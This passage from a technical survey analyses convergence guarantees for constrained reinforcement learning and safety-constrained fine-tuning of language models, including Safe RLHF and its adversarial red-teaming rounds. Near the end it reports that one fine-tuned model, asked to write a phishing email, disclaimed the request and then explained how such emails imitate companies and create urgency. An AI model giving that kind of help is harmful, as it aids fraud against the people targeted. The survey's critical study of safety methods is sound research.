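| PointGoal | 23.8 (37.9) | 19.3 (23.3) | 20.4 (28.2) | 9.4 (22.5) |
| CarButton | 2.3 (53.4) | 1.1 (34.0) | 1.1 (33.5) | 0.3 (39.2) |

PointPush best supports the paper's argument, since C3PO earned more than four times as much reward there as any other method in the table and stayed within the limit. On Humanoid and RacecarCircle, it left most of the budget unused and earned the least reward of the four methods. It exceeded the limit on PointGoal and reached more than twice the limit on CarButton. The paper also shows learning curves in which staying feasible early goes with a higher final reward, but some of these were hand-picked, according to the caption.

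The results show that policies can satisfy the same constraint and still differ widely in reward. On RacecarCircle, P3O and CPO were both feasible, but P3O earned a reward of 0.9 at a cost of 13.1, while CPO earned 29.8. Rewards can also differ between policies that are close to the cost limit. On PointGoal, PPO-Lag and C-TRPO both used at least 90% of the budget, but one earned half as much as the other. Final scores can't establish that the weaker policies are local optima, because slow training or poorly chosen settings could produce the same scores.

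### Improving reward and safety together

Another group of methods addresses the conflict between the reward and cost gradients. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) proposes PCRPO, which sets a band around the cost limit. Above the band, it only reduces the cost, and below the band, it only increases the reward. Inside the band, it averages the direction that raises the reward and the direction that lowers the cost. If the two directions are more than 90 degrees apart, it first removes from each the component that opposes the other.

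Gu and colleagues claim that this guarantees steady improvement and convergence to "the optimal performance". Their proof shows improvement in the reward minus the cost, weighted equally, a quantity that does not include the limit $d$. For the driver this quantity is 0.5 at $p=0$ and about −0.09 at the best policy that meets the original limit of 0.2, so converging to its maximum would mean breaking the limit. They also prove only the improvement inequality, and a quantity can rise at every update without approaching its maximum.

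The theorems exclude update directions exactly 180 degrees apart, but these occur at every KKT point on the boundary with a positive multiplier. There $\nabla J_R=\lambda\nabla J_C$, so the directions that raise the reward and lower the cost are opposite, and the projected update is zero. The update is also zero at many policies that aren't KKT points. With a limit of 0.2 and a fixed band of 0.05 on each side, the driver starting at $p=1$ stops changing soon after $p$ passes 0.920, where the cost is 0.15. Starting from $p=0.85$, it stops near $p=0.860$, with a cost of about 0.25. Shrinking the band during training, as some versions of PCRPO do, reduces both errors. The published proof doesn't establish that PCRPO converges to a feasible KKT point, although Fan and colleagues credit it with doing so.

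*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) points out that PCRPO's proof covers only the sum, and proves a stronger result for a new method, CCPO. CCPO replaces the expected cost with a risk score between 0 and 1, which is higher when violations are larger or come sooner. When the gradients conflict, CCPO projects them as PCRPO does but weights them so both contribute equally. If the gradients are exact and not directly opposed, and the step is small enough, every such update raises the reward and lowers the risk.

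The proof guarantees only the sign of each change. To first order, both gains are proportional to $\sin^2\psi$, where $\psi$ is the angle between the two directions. At 175 degrees this factor is 0.0076, so the gains are less than 1% of what they would be at a right angle. Even many such improvements could add up to very little.

A second theorem assumes gradient domination for the risk, which again excludes stationary points with high risk. Under this assumption, the run reaches near-minimal risk in a bounded number of updates, and later reaches a policy at which the two gradients nearly balance. Hao and colleagues don't bound how far that policy's reward is from the best possible. If the expected cost serves as the risk score, the driver's two directions are exactly opposed for every $p$ above $1/3$. CCPO then follows the risk direction alone and takes the driver to $p=1$. The gradients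 balance there, so the policy meets the theorem's final condition even though its reward is zero.

The method did much better than that in experiments. The share of episodes with a violation and the average return on three Safety Gymnasium tasks were as follows:

| Method | PointGoal | CarGoal | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO | 4.9%, 23.7 | 0.5%, 28.6 | 4.5%, 13.9 |
| PCRPO | 42.8%, 22.0 | 11.9%, 24.9 | 6.6%, 15.2 |
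| CPO | 50.2%, 22.4 | 46.9%, 12.7 | 26.1%, 17.7 |
| P3O | 17.4%, 6.8 | 12.6%, 7.8 | 7.3%, 0.6 |

The comparison somewhat favors CCPO, because CPO and P3O limit the average cost and aren't designed to make violations rare. But PCRPO and P3O had similar violation rates on RacecarGoal, and P3O received almost no reward.

Hao and colleagues also used an emergency-braking task simple enough for them to compute the best solution for each starting state. After 1,600 updates, CCPO avoided a collision from all 15 starting states, and its driving cost, which penalizes hard braking among other things, averaged 1.05% above the optimum. CPO was equally safe, but its driving cost was 39% above the optimum. Without the computed optimum, researchers could not have known from CPO's safety alone that a much better safe policy existed.

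## Safety constraints in language model fine-tuning

In the robot experiments, a simulator counts collisions, but no simulator can count the harm in a chatbot's answers, so developers train a second neural network to score how harmful each answer is. They then fine-tune the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average score below a limit. In CMDP terms, the prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, and the harm score is the cost. A convergence proof would therefore apply to the scores, and to actual harm only to the extent that the scores measure it accurately.

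### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then trains the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward. A single preference ranking mixes helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict, since the most detailed answer to a dangerous question may be both the most helpful and the most harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates the two. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labeled each response as safe or harmful. *Safe RLHF* uses the helpfulness rankings to train a reward model $r(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$. It uses the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels to train a cost model $C(x,y)$, which is meant to give more harmful responses higher scores, with zero as the boundary between safe and harmful.

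Dai and colleagues wanted every response to score at most zero, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. They therefore limited the average score, $J_C(\theta)\le d$. Their algorithm trains the language model with PPO on a weighted combination of reward and cost, and updates the multiplier by

$$\ln\lambda\ \leftarrow\ \ln\lambda+\alpha\lambda\,(J_C(\theta)-d),$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate. They applied this to Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, in three rounds. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current model and added the prompts that succeeded to the training data.

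Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to a set of test prompts to be harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model, which was also more helpful. The adaptive multiplier balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. But Dai and colleagues do not prove that training converges or that the final model meets its limit. Their evidence is experimental, and the earlier failures of multiplier methods could in principle occur here too.

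### Concave in responses but not in weights

Safe RLHF, like most methods of this kind, also penalizes the KL divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the language model before this stage of training. The problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,$$

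where $\beta>0$ is the strength of the penalty. Rewards and costs are linear in the probabilities of the responses, and the penalty makes the objective strictly concave in them. For each multiplier, the Lagrangian then has exactly one maximizer:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,C(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

This removes ties like the one between actions A and B, where the optimal multiplier didn't determine the policy. Under Slater's condition the duality gap is zero, so $\pi_\lambda$ at the optimal multiplier is the best feasible policy.

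The objective need not be concave in the network's weights, however. The driver from the running example can serve as a tiny language model that writes two tokens, each of them 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The response 11 costs 0, 00 costs 0.5, and 01 and 10 cost 1. With a reference model at $p=0.5$, the second derivative of the Lagrangian in $p$ is

$$3\lambda-\frac{2\beta}{p(1-p)}.$$

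For $\beta=0.1$ this is positive at $p=0.5$ once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.27, so the Lagrangian is convex there instead of concave. If training starts at the reference model with a multiplier of 1, the policy moves toward $p=0$ and the cost stays near 0.5 while the multiplier grows without bound. Making the Lagrangian concave at the multiplier required by a cost limit of 0.2 would take a penalty about forty times stronger, which would outweigh the reward.

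A real language model is less restricted because each token can depend on the ones before it. But the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so changing its answer to one prompt can change its answers to others.

### Choosing the multiplier before training

Because the maximizer has a formula, the dual function has one too:

$$q(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ln\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,(C(x,y)-d)}{\beta}\Big)\Big].$$

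Computing the dual function $q$ requires responses only from the reference model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) use this in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* to find the multiplier $\lambda$ before any fine-tuning. They sample responses from the reference model, score them, and minimize $q$, which is convex. They then fine-tune the language model once with $r-\lambda C$ as a fixed reward, so the multiplier can't oscillate during training.

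Their Theorem 3 bounds the constraint violation when the cost model is imperfect. Let $\varepsilon_C$ be the root-mean-square error in the predicted cost difference between two random responses from the reference model. If the estimated problem is strictly feasible and the true optimum satisfies the estimated constraint, then with high probability the new policy exceeds the true limit by at most order $\varepsilon_C$.

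The constant hidden in "order" can be large, because fine-tuning changes which responses are common. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response once in 100,000 times. Its true cost is 1, but the cost model scores it 0, like the harmless responses. The reward model scores it one point higher than the others. The error $\varepsilon_C$ is about 0.0045. With $\beta=0.1$, the value in Huang and colleagues' main experiments, the formula makes the response $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$ times as likely relative to the others. The fine-tuned policy gives it 18% of the time, so the true average cost is 0.18 while the estimated cost is zero.

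The theorem also describes the policy given by the formula and has no error term for a network that fails to match it. For the two-token model with $\beta=0.1$ and a limit of 0.26, the method calculates a multiplier of 1.98, which would be correct if the model could represent any distribution. But the best single $p$ for that multiplier is almost exactly 0, so even perfect fine-tuning would give a cost of 0.5, nearly twice the limit.

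In practice, the fine-tuned networks came much closer to the formula. Huang and colleagues scored 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and fine-tuned Alpaca-7B with eight multipliers. The constraint required a minimum gain in average safety score over the reference model.

| Multiplier | Predicted gain | Measured gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
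| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

For the three largest multipliers, most of the interval lies below the prediction, so a designer who required exactly the predicted gain would probably have fallen slightly short. Because the same cost model provided the training scores and measured the result, the experiment tests how well a network can follow the formula, but not the cost model's errors, which are the subject of Theorem 3.

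### Accounting for the network

Zhang and colleagues use a form of dual descent, and their theorems account for the network's limitations. The constraint values of the policy they obtain differ from those of the best feasible policy by at most order $\sqrt\nu$, where $\nu$ measures how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy. This also bounds the constraint violation, as in Elenter and colleagues' result for supervised learning, and the bound again shrinks slowly as $\nu$ decreases because of the square root.

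The main theorems assume that each round finds the exact maximum of the Lagrangian over the weights, but gradient training may not find it, however small $\nu$ is. In experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared the safety gains they requested with those they obtained, again measured by the cost model used in training.

Other work does not analyze how training changes the model's weights. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reinforcement learning stage. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) proves bounds on the reward shortfall and the constraint violation for a version of DPO with a Lagrange multiplier. It leaves parameterized policies to future work because they can make the problem nonconvex. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026)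 keeps the model's weights frozen and trades off reward against cost while the model generates text.

### A guarantee for the last model

Multiplier updates like those in Safe RLHF have no guarantee for the final model, even when the problem is convex over response distributions. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) proves such a guarantee for a method that predicts the next policy and multiplier before each update, much as ReLOAD predicts the next gradient. This is the strongest of the 2026 results for constrained fine-tuning discussed here.

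Let $\pi^\star$ and $\lambda^\star$ be the optimal policy and multipliers, and $\pi_t$ and $\lambda_t$ those after $t$ updates. Theorem 3.4 states that

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(\pi^\star\|\pi_t)\big]+\|\lambda^\star-\lambda_t\|^2\ \le\ K\rho^{\,t-1}$$

for constants $K$ and $\rho<1$. It assumes Slater's condition, bounded scores, and a reference model that gives every response at least some probability $p_{\min}>0$. The theorem also implies a bound on the violation. If scores lie between −1 and 1, a policy whose KL divergence from $\pi^\star$ is 0.0002 exceeds the limit by at most $\sqrt{2\times0.0002}=0.02$, and this excess shrinks geometrically as training continues.

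Theorem 3.4 covers exact updates over all response distributions. For networks, Corollary 3.10 adds an error term, so the final policy converges only to a neighborhood of the optimum. The size of this neighborhood depends on the error in each update and on $p_{\min}$, which is below $10^{-2300}$ for a language model with 32,000 possible tokens and responses of 512 tokens. The corollary also assumes that some setting of the weights is strictly feasible, that the allowed weights form a convex set, and that the log-probabilities of responses change at a bounded rate as the weights change.

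The corollary fails for the two-token model, even though the model meets these assumptions when $p$ is a logistic function of a parameter between −10 and 10. Suppose training starts from $p=0.5$ with a multiplier of zero, and uses exact gradients, $\beta=0.1$, a cost limit of 0.2 and the step sizes that Li and colleagues suggest. After six updates $p$ is below $1/3$, and it then falls almost to zero. The cost stays near 0.5, above the limit, so the multiplier grows without bound, whereas the corollary puts a finite bound on its distance from $\lambda^\star$. The set of response distributions need not be convex even when the set of weights is, and this model can't represent a mixture of 00 and 11. The guarantee therefore holds for unrestricted distributions, but the stated assumptions aren't enough to extend it to networks in general.

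The experiments support the claim that the method is more stable. On a problem with one prompt and two responses, standard updates kept oscillating while the new method converged. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca-7B with step sizes large enough to make standard training unstable, and the new method met the constraint and earned a higher reward. Here they used ordinary PPO for the policy and applied the prediction only to the multiplier, so they didn't test the algorithm in the theorem. They evaluated the results with learned reward and cost models.

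### The cost model's limit and actual harm

None of these theorems guarantees that a model is safer than its cost scores indicate. Dai and colleagues tested each round's cost model against human labels that it hadn't seen in training.

| Round | Correctly labels a response safe or harmful | Correctly ranks two responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.6% | 74.5% |
| 2 | 84.5% | 76.1% |
| 3 | 85.9% | 74.2% |

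Labeling accuracy dropped in the second round, when researchers began adding successful attacks to the data. This fits the idea that a cost model is less reliable on prompts chosen to defeat the language model, although the test data also changed in other ways. The human judgments are also noisy, since crowdworkers comparing responses for safety agreed with one another only 66.5% of the time.

The third cost model's 14% error rate makes it difficult to use for checking a language model that is rarely harmful. If its errors were equally common on safe and harmful responses, it would flag about 16% of the responses in a set where 2.45% were harmful. About 87% of those flags would be false alarms, and it would miss about one in seven of the harmful responses.

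The final model was trained under a limit of −3 on its average cost score, well on the safe side of the cost model's boundary, yet crowdworkers still found 2.45% of its responses harmful. Errors in the cost model may explain only some of these responses, because a low average allows some high scores, and the paper doesn't report whether the final model met the limit on the test prompts.

Other judges also confirm that the scores are informative. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare their fine-tuned models with the reference model, larger multipliers generally made responses safer and less helpful, as the cost model had predicted. But a comparison with the reference model can't show how many responses are harmful. When asked how to write a phishing email, their model with a multiplier of 2 replied that this can't be done legally, then explained how such emails imitate real companies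 and create urgency.

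## From bounded expected cost to safe behaviour

If a convergence proof is correct, its assumptions hold and the final policy is feasible, then $J_C(\theta)\le d$. This inequality bounds the average discounted cost, as the designers scored it, over many episodes in the training environment. It does not limit the cost of any particular episode.

If each violation costs 1 and there is no discounting, a policy has an expected cost of 0.2 whether it commits one violation in 20% of episodes or twenty violations in 1% of episodes. An expected cost of 0.2 does mean that at most 20% of episodes contain a violation, but that is a weak guarantee for a car. Optimal policies also tend to incur as much cost as the limit allows. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small problem in which the best policy under a limit of $c$ on expected damage takes the damaging action with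 probability $c/(1+c)$, or one time in six for $c=0.2$.

Discounting weakens the guarantee further, because a violation at step $t$ counts only $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma=0.99$:

| Step of the violation | Discounted cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 0.13 |
| 500 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 |

A limit of 0.2 therefore allows a policy that commits one violation in every episode, always at step 161 or later. It also allows a policy that is safe for 619 steps and then commits a violation at every step after that.

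### Limiting the chance of an unsafe episode

A chance constraint limits how often things go wrong at all. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, require the agent to stay in a safe set for a whole episode with high probability:

$$\Pr(S_t\in\mathcal S_{\text{safe}}\ \text{for all}\ t=0,\dots,T)\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

An ordinary cost limit can enforce a chance constraint. Let $N$ be the number of steps an episode spends outside the safe set. Since $N$ is a whole number, $\Pr(N\ge1)\le\mathbb E[N]$, so an undiscounted limit of $\mathbb E[N]\le\delta$ keeps the probability of spending any step outside the safe set to at most $\delta$.

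A policy can satisfy the chance constraint and still exceed the cumulative limit. With $\delta=0.05$, a policy that leaves the safe set in 4% of episodes, for ten steps each time, satisfies the chance constraint, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.4, eight times the cumulative limit. Enforcing the cumulative limit excludes such policies, so it can reduce the achievable reward. Chen and colleagues prove that this reduction is at most $\hat\lambda\,\delta\,T/(T+1)$, where $\hat\lambda$ is the optimal multiplier for the cumulative limit, if the policy class can represent every policy.

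Constraining the probability directly avoids that loss but gives up the linear structure of a CMDP. Suppose an agent acts twice in the same state, where action A costs 1 and action B costs nothing. It could toss a coin to choose each action, or toss once and take the chosen action twice. Both policies have the same occupancy measure and an expected cost of 1, but the total cost is 2 in a quarter of episodes under the first policy and in half under the second. The occupancy measure therefore no longer determines whether a policy is feasible.

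Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, recover a step-by-step calculation by tracking the remaining cost budget. For finite problems, they prove that the number of samples needed for a given accuracy in the reward grows at the same rate as without a chance constraint. Certifying safety with a margin of $\rho$ in the violation probability adds a term that grows as $1/\rho^2$. The theorem assumes a solver that finds a nearly optimal policy for the estimated model, but they don't claim that it runs in polynomial time. For randomized policies, they prove that a gradient method approximately satisfies the KKT conditions on average, and they validate each accepted policy separately. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies the stricter requirement that accumulated cost stay within a budget at every moment. Finding any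 nontrivial approximately optimal policy is then NP-hard, but the problem becomes tractable in many cases if the cost may slightly exceed the budget.

Chance constraints also have their own stationary points. A policy that is certain to fail minimizes the probability of a safe episode, because a probability can't be negative. If that probability is differentiable and the parameters can move in any direction, its gradient is zero at this policy, which is therefore an infeasible stationary point. If $\delta=0$, every feasible policy maximizes the probability of a safe episode, and MFCQ fails as it does for a cost limit of zero.

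Suppose that an episode is safe only if the driver behind the cyclist holds back twice, each time with probability $p$. The probability of a safe episode is then $p^2$, which has zero slope at $p=0$. A multiplier method that starts by following the reward ends at $p=0$, as in the variant with a switching cost of 0.5.

Sampling makes the flat region worse. The simplest gradient estimate that Chen and colleagues derive is zero unless the whole episode is safe, so at $p=0.1$, 99% of the driver's episodes would contribute nothing. A second version uses a predicted probability of staying safe, so an episode that becomes unsafe late still provides information. Their feasibility theorem covers only the average over the run. It also requires maximizing the Lagrangian almost exactly in each round, whereas the algorithm they test takes one gradient step.

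In one test, a simulated lunar lander had to keep its speed below a limit throughout the descent in 95% of episodes. Over ten runs, the average share of safe episodes was 84.3% without a constraint, 89.0% with a cumulative constraint and 95.3% with the second version of the proposed method. On a task in which a simulated car must reach goals, the method scored 99.1% for safety and earned a reward of 14.6, compared with 89.4% and 7.9 for the cumulative constraint.

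Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the robust safe gradient flow to chance constraints and to the biased estimates that PPO produces. If training starts from a safe policy, then with high probability no policy in a run of fixed length exceeds the limit by more than

$$\bar c=\zeta+\epsilon+\frac{(\sqrt n\,\tilde\zeta+\epsilon)^2}{2\alpha(\beta-Lh)}.$$

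Here $\zeta$ and $\tilde\zeta$ bound the bias in the constraint estimate and in each component of its gradient, $\epsilon$ is the sampling error, $n$ is the number of parameters, $h$ is the largest step size, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $L$ have the same roles as before. A designer can compensate by tightening the constraint by $\bar c$, but if the permitted failure probability is 5%, this works only when $\bar c$ is below 0.05. In a network with a million parameters, a bias of just 0.001 per gradient component makes $\sqrt n\,\tilde\zeta$ equal to 1.

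The convergence theorem assumes that, throughout the region where training takes place, the update problem has a solution that satisfies the constraints with some margin. This assumption excludes any policy that is certain to fail.

### A bound from the mean and variance

To avoid having to count rare failures, Tangri and Calliess use Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's. Let an episode's total cost $C$ have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\ell>\mu$ be a threshold. For any $u\ge0$, the event $C\ge\ell$ implies $(C-\mu+u)^2\ge(\ell-\mu+u)^2$, so Markov's inequality gives

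$$\Pr(C\ge\ell)\ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2+u^2}{(\ell-\mu+u)^2}.$$

The right side is smallest at $u=\sigma^2/(\ell-\mu)$, where it becomes

$$\Pr(C\ge\ell)\ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(\ell-\mu)^2}.$$

Requiring this to be at most $\varepsilon$ gives the constraint

$$\Big(\frac1\varepsilon-1\Big)\sigma^2\ \le\ (\ell-\mu)^2,\qquad \mu\le\ell.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.02$, the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the threshold. No tighter bound that uses only the mean and variance holds for all distributions, but this one can be very conservative for a particular distribution. If an episode costs 1 with probability $a$ and 0 otherwise, and $\ell=0.5$, the constraint limits $a$ to about 0.5%, a quarter of the permitted 2%.

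The optimization is harder because the variance contains the square of an expected cost, which no sum of per-step costs can reproduce. The method, Canary, adds the accumulated cost to the state to estimate the second moment step by step, then approximates the squared mean separately. The constraint can also be degenerate. At a policy whose cost is always exactly $\ell$, both $\sigma^2$ and $\ell-\mu$ are zero, so the gradient of the variance constraint vanishes if the parameters can move in any direction. The bound doesn't remove the driver's trap either. With $\ell=0.2$, the policy $p=0$ has no variance but a mean of 0.5, and a small increase in $p$ raises both.

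The advantage is that the mean and variance can be estimated from every episode with a nonzero cost, whereas a method that counts failures learns only from the episodes that exceed the threshold. This helps when small costs are common, as with energy use, but not when the only cost is a rare collision.

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on the three tasks in which CPO usually missed the same 2% target: a four-legged robot with a limited battery (EcoAnt), a robot that must reach goals while avoiding hazards (PointGoal), and a small frozen-lake grid (IcyLake). The table compares Canary with CVaR-CPO, which limits the conditional value at risk. The results are averages over the second half of training in 30 runs.

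| Task | Method | Probability of exceeding threshold | Runs that met the target | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

Canary was the most reliable method overall, though it earned less reward. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every run ended without satisfying the Cantelli constraint. Guaranteeing the 2% target requires the mean cost to be seven standard deviations below the threshold, but it was typically 6.1 below on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. At those distances, the inequality only guarantees failure rates of at most 2.6% and 3.8%. The policies still met the target because the bound was loose for their cost distributions. Assuming a bell curve would have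 been a far worse mistake, since it predicts failure rates 30,000 to two million times lower than the measured ones.

### When a constraint becomes impossible to meet

A state-wise constraint must hold at every step. Meeting it now may not be enough, because the agent can reach a state from which no action prevents a later violation. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a car that can brake at no more than 10 m/s². From a speed of $v$ it needs $v^2/20$ meters to stop. At 20 m/s and 15 meters from an obstacle, the car has not hit anything, but even with full braking it will crash a second later at about 10 m/s. A controller that checks the constraint only for the next nine steps of 0.1 seconds will still find actions that satisfy it.

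Yang and colleagues call a state initially feasible if some policy satisfies the constraint that the controller checks there. The state is endlessly feasible if every such policy leads only to states that are also initially feasible. In their simulations, checking two steps ahead caused crashes from states where the car could have stopped in time. Checking ten steps ahead nearly eliminated these crashes.

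A better solution is to constrain a function that accounts for the whole future. For the car, it is

$$F(d,v)=\frac{v^2}{20}-d,$$

where $d$ is now the distance to the obstacle. The car can stop in time exactly when $F\le0$, and full braking then keeps $F\le0$, so a constraint on the next state never becomes impossible.

For other systems, designers usually have to learn such a function. One choice is the expected number of future violations, with a limit of zero. This is equivalent to a state-wise constraint, but MFCQ fails again. Another choice is the worst value of the constraint function at any future time. For the car, this measures the closest approach to the obstacle, so a safe policy can satisfy the constraint with a margin. But a maximum over time has kinks where two moments are equally dangerous, and the gradient may not exist there.

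State-wise constraints can also make a problem infeasible. If some training episodes start at 20 m/s and 15 meters from the obstacle, no policy is safe from every start, although one may still meet a positive limit on the average cost. Designers therefore need to know which starting states allow a policy to stay safe. Yang and colleagues note that neural networks can approximate this set of states but lose the strict guarantee, and that finding the largest such set remains difficult for complex systems.

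### When the deployed environment is different

Small errors in a simulator can add up. Suppose a policy has zero cost in simulation, but in reality each step carries a 0.1% chance of entering a state that the robot can't leave and that costs 1 per step. With $\gamma=0.99$, the real expected discounted cost is about 9.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) requires the constraint to hold for all transition probabilities in a chosen uncertainty set. Its method improves the worst-case reward within a trust region, then projects the policy toward satisfying the constraint in the worst case. The paper bounds the possible violation after each update, assuming that the algorithm can find the worst model to within a given error. The bound still allows violations. With $\gamma=0.99$, four actions and a trust region of 0.01, it allows a violation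 of more than 400,000, although the constrained total can't exceed 100. It is looser than the bound for ordinary Constrained Policy Optimization partly because the worst model changes when the policy does.

In two of three small test problems, the method met the worst-case constraint while a similar method without protection against mismatch did not. In the third, all methods met it. On a simulated task with added noise, the trained policy satisfied the constraint and earned more reward than two nonrobust methods.

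Protecting against mismatch makes the optimization harder in theory too. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* gives an example with a positive duality gap that needs only two states and one uncertain transition probability. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* notes that, even for a fixed multiplier, the usual robust planning method can't find the best policy for the Lagrangian. A larger uncertainty set covers more environments but leaves fewer feasible policies, and the guarantee still doesn't cover environments outside the set.

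Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues transferred policies from simulation to a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Crazyflie drone without further training, and the drone flew between waypoints without collisions. Their theorem bounds violations in the training environment, which was the simulator. They acknowledge that their implementation didn't meet all of the theorem's assumptions.
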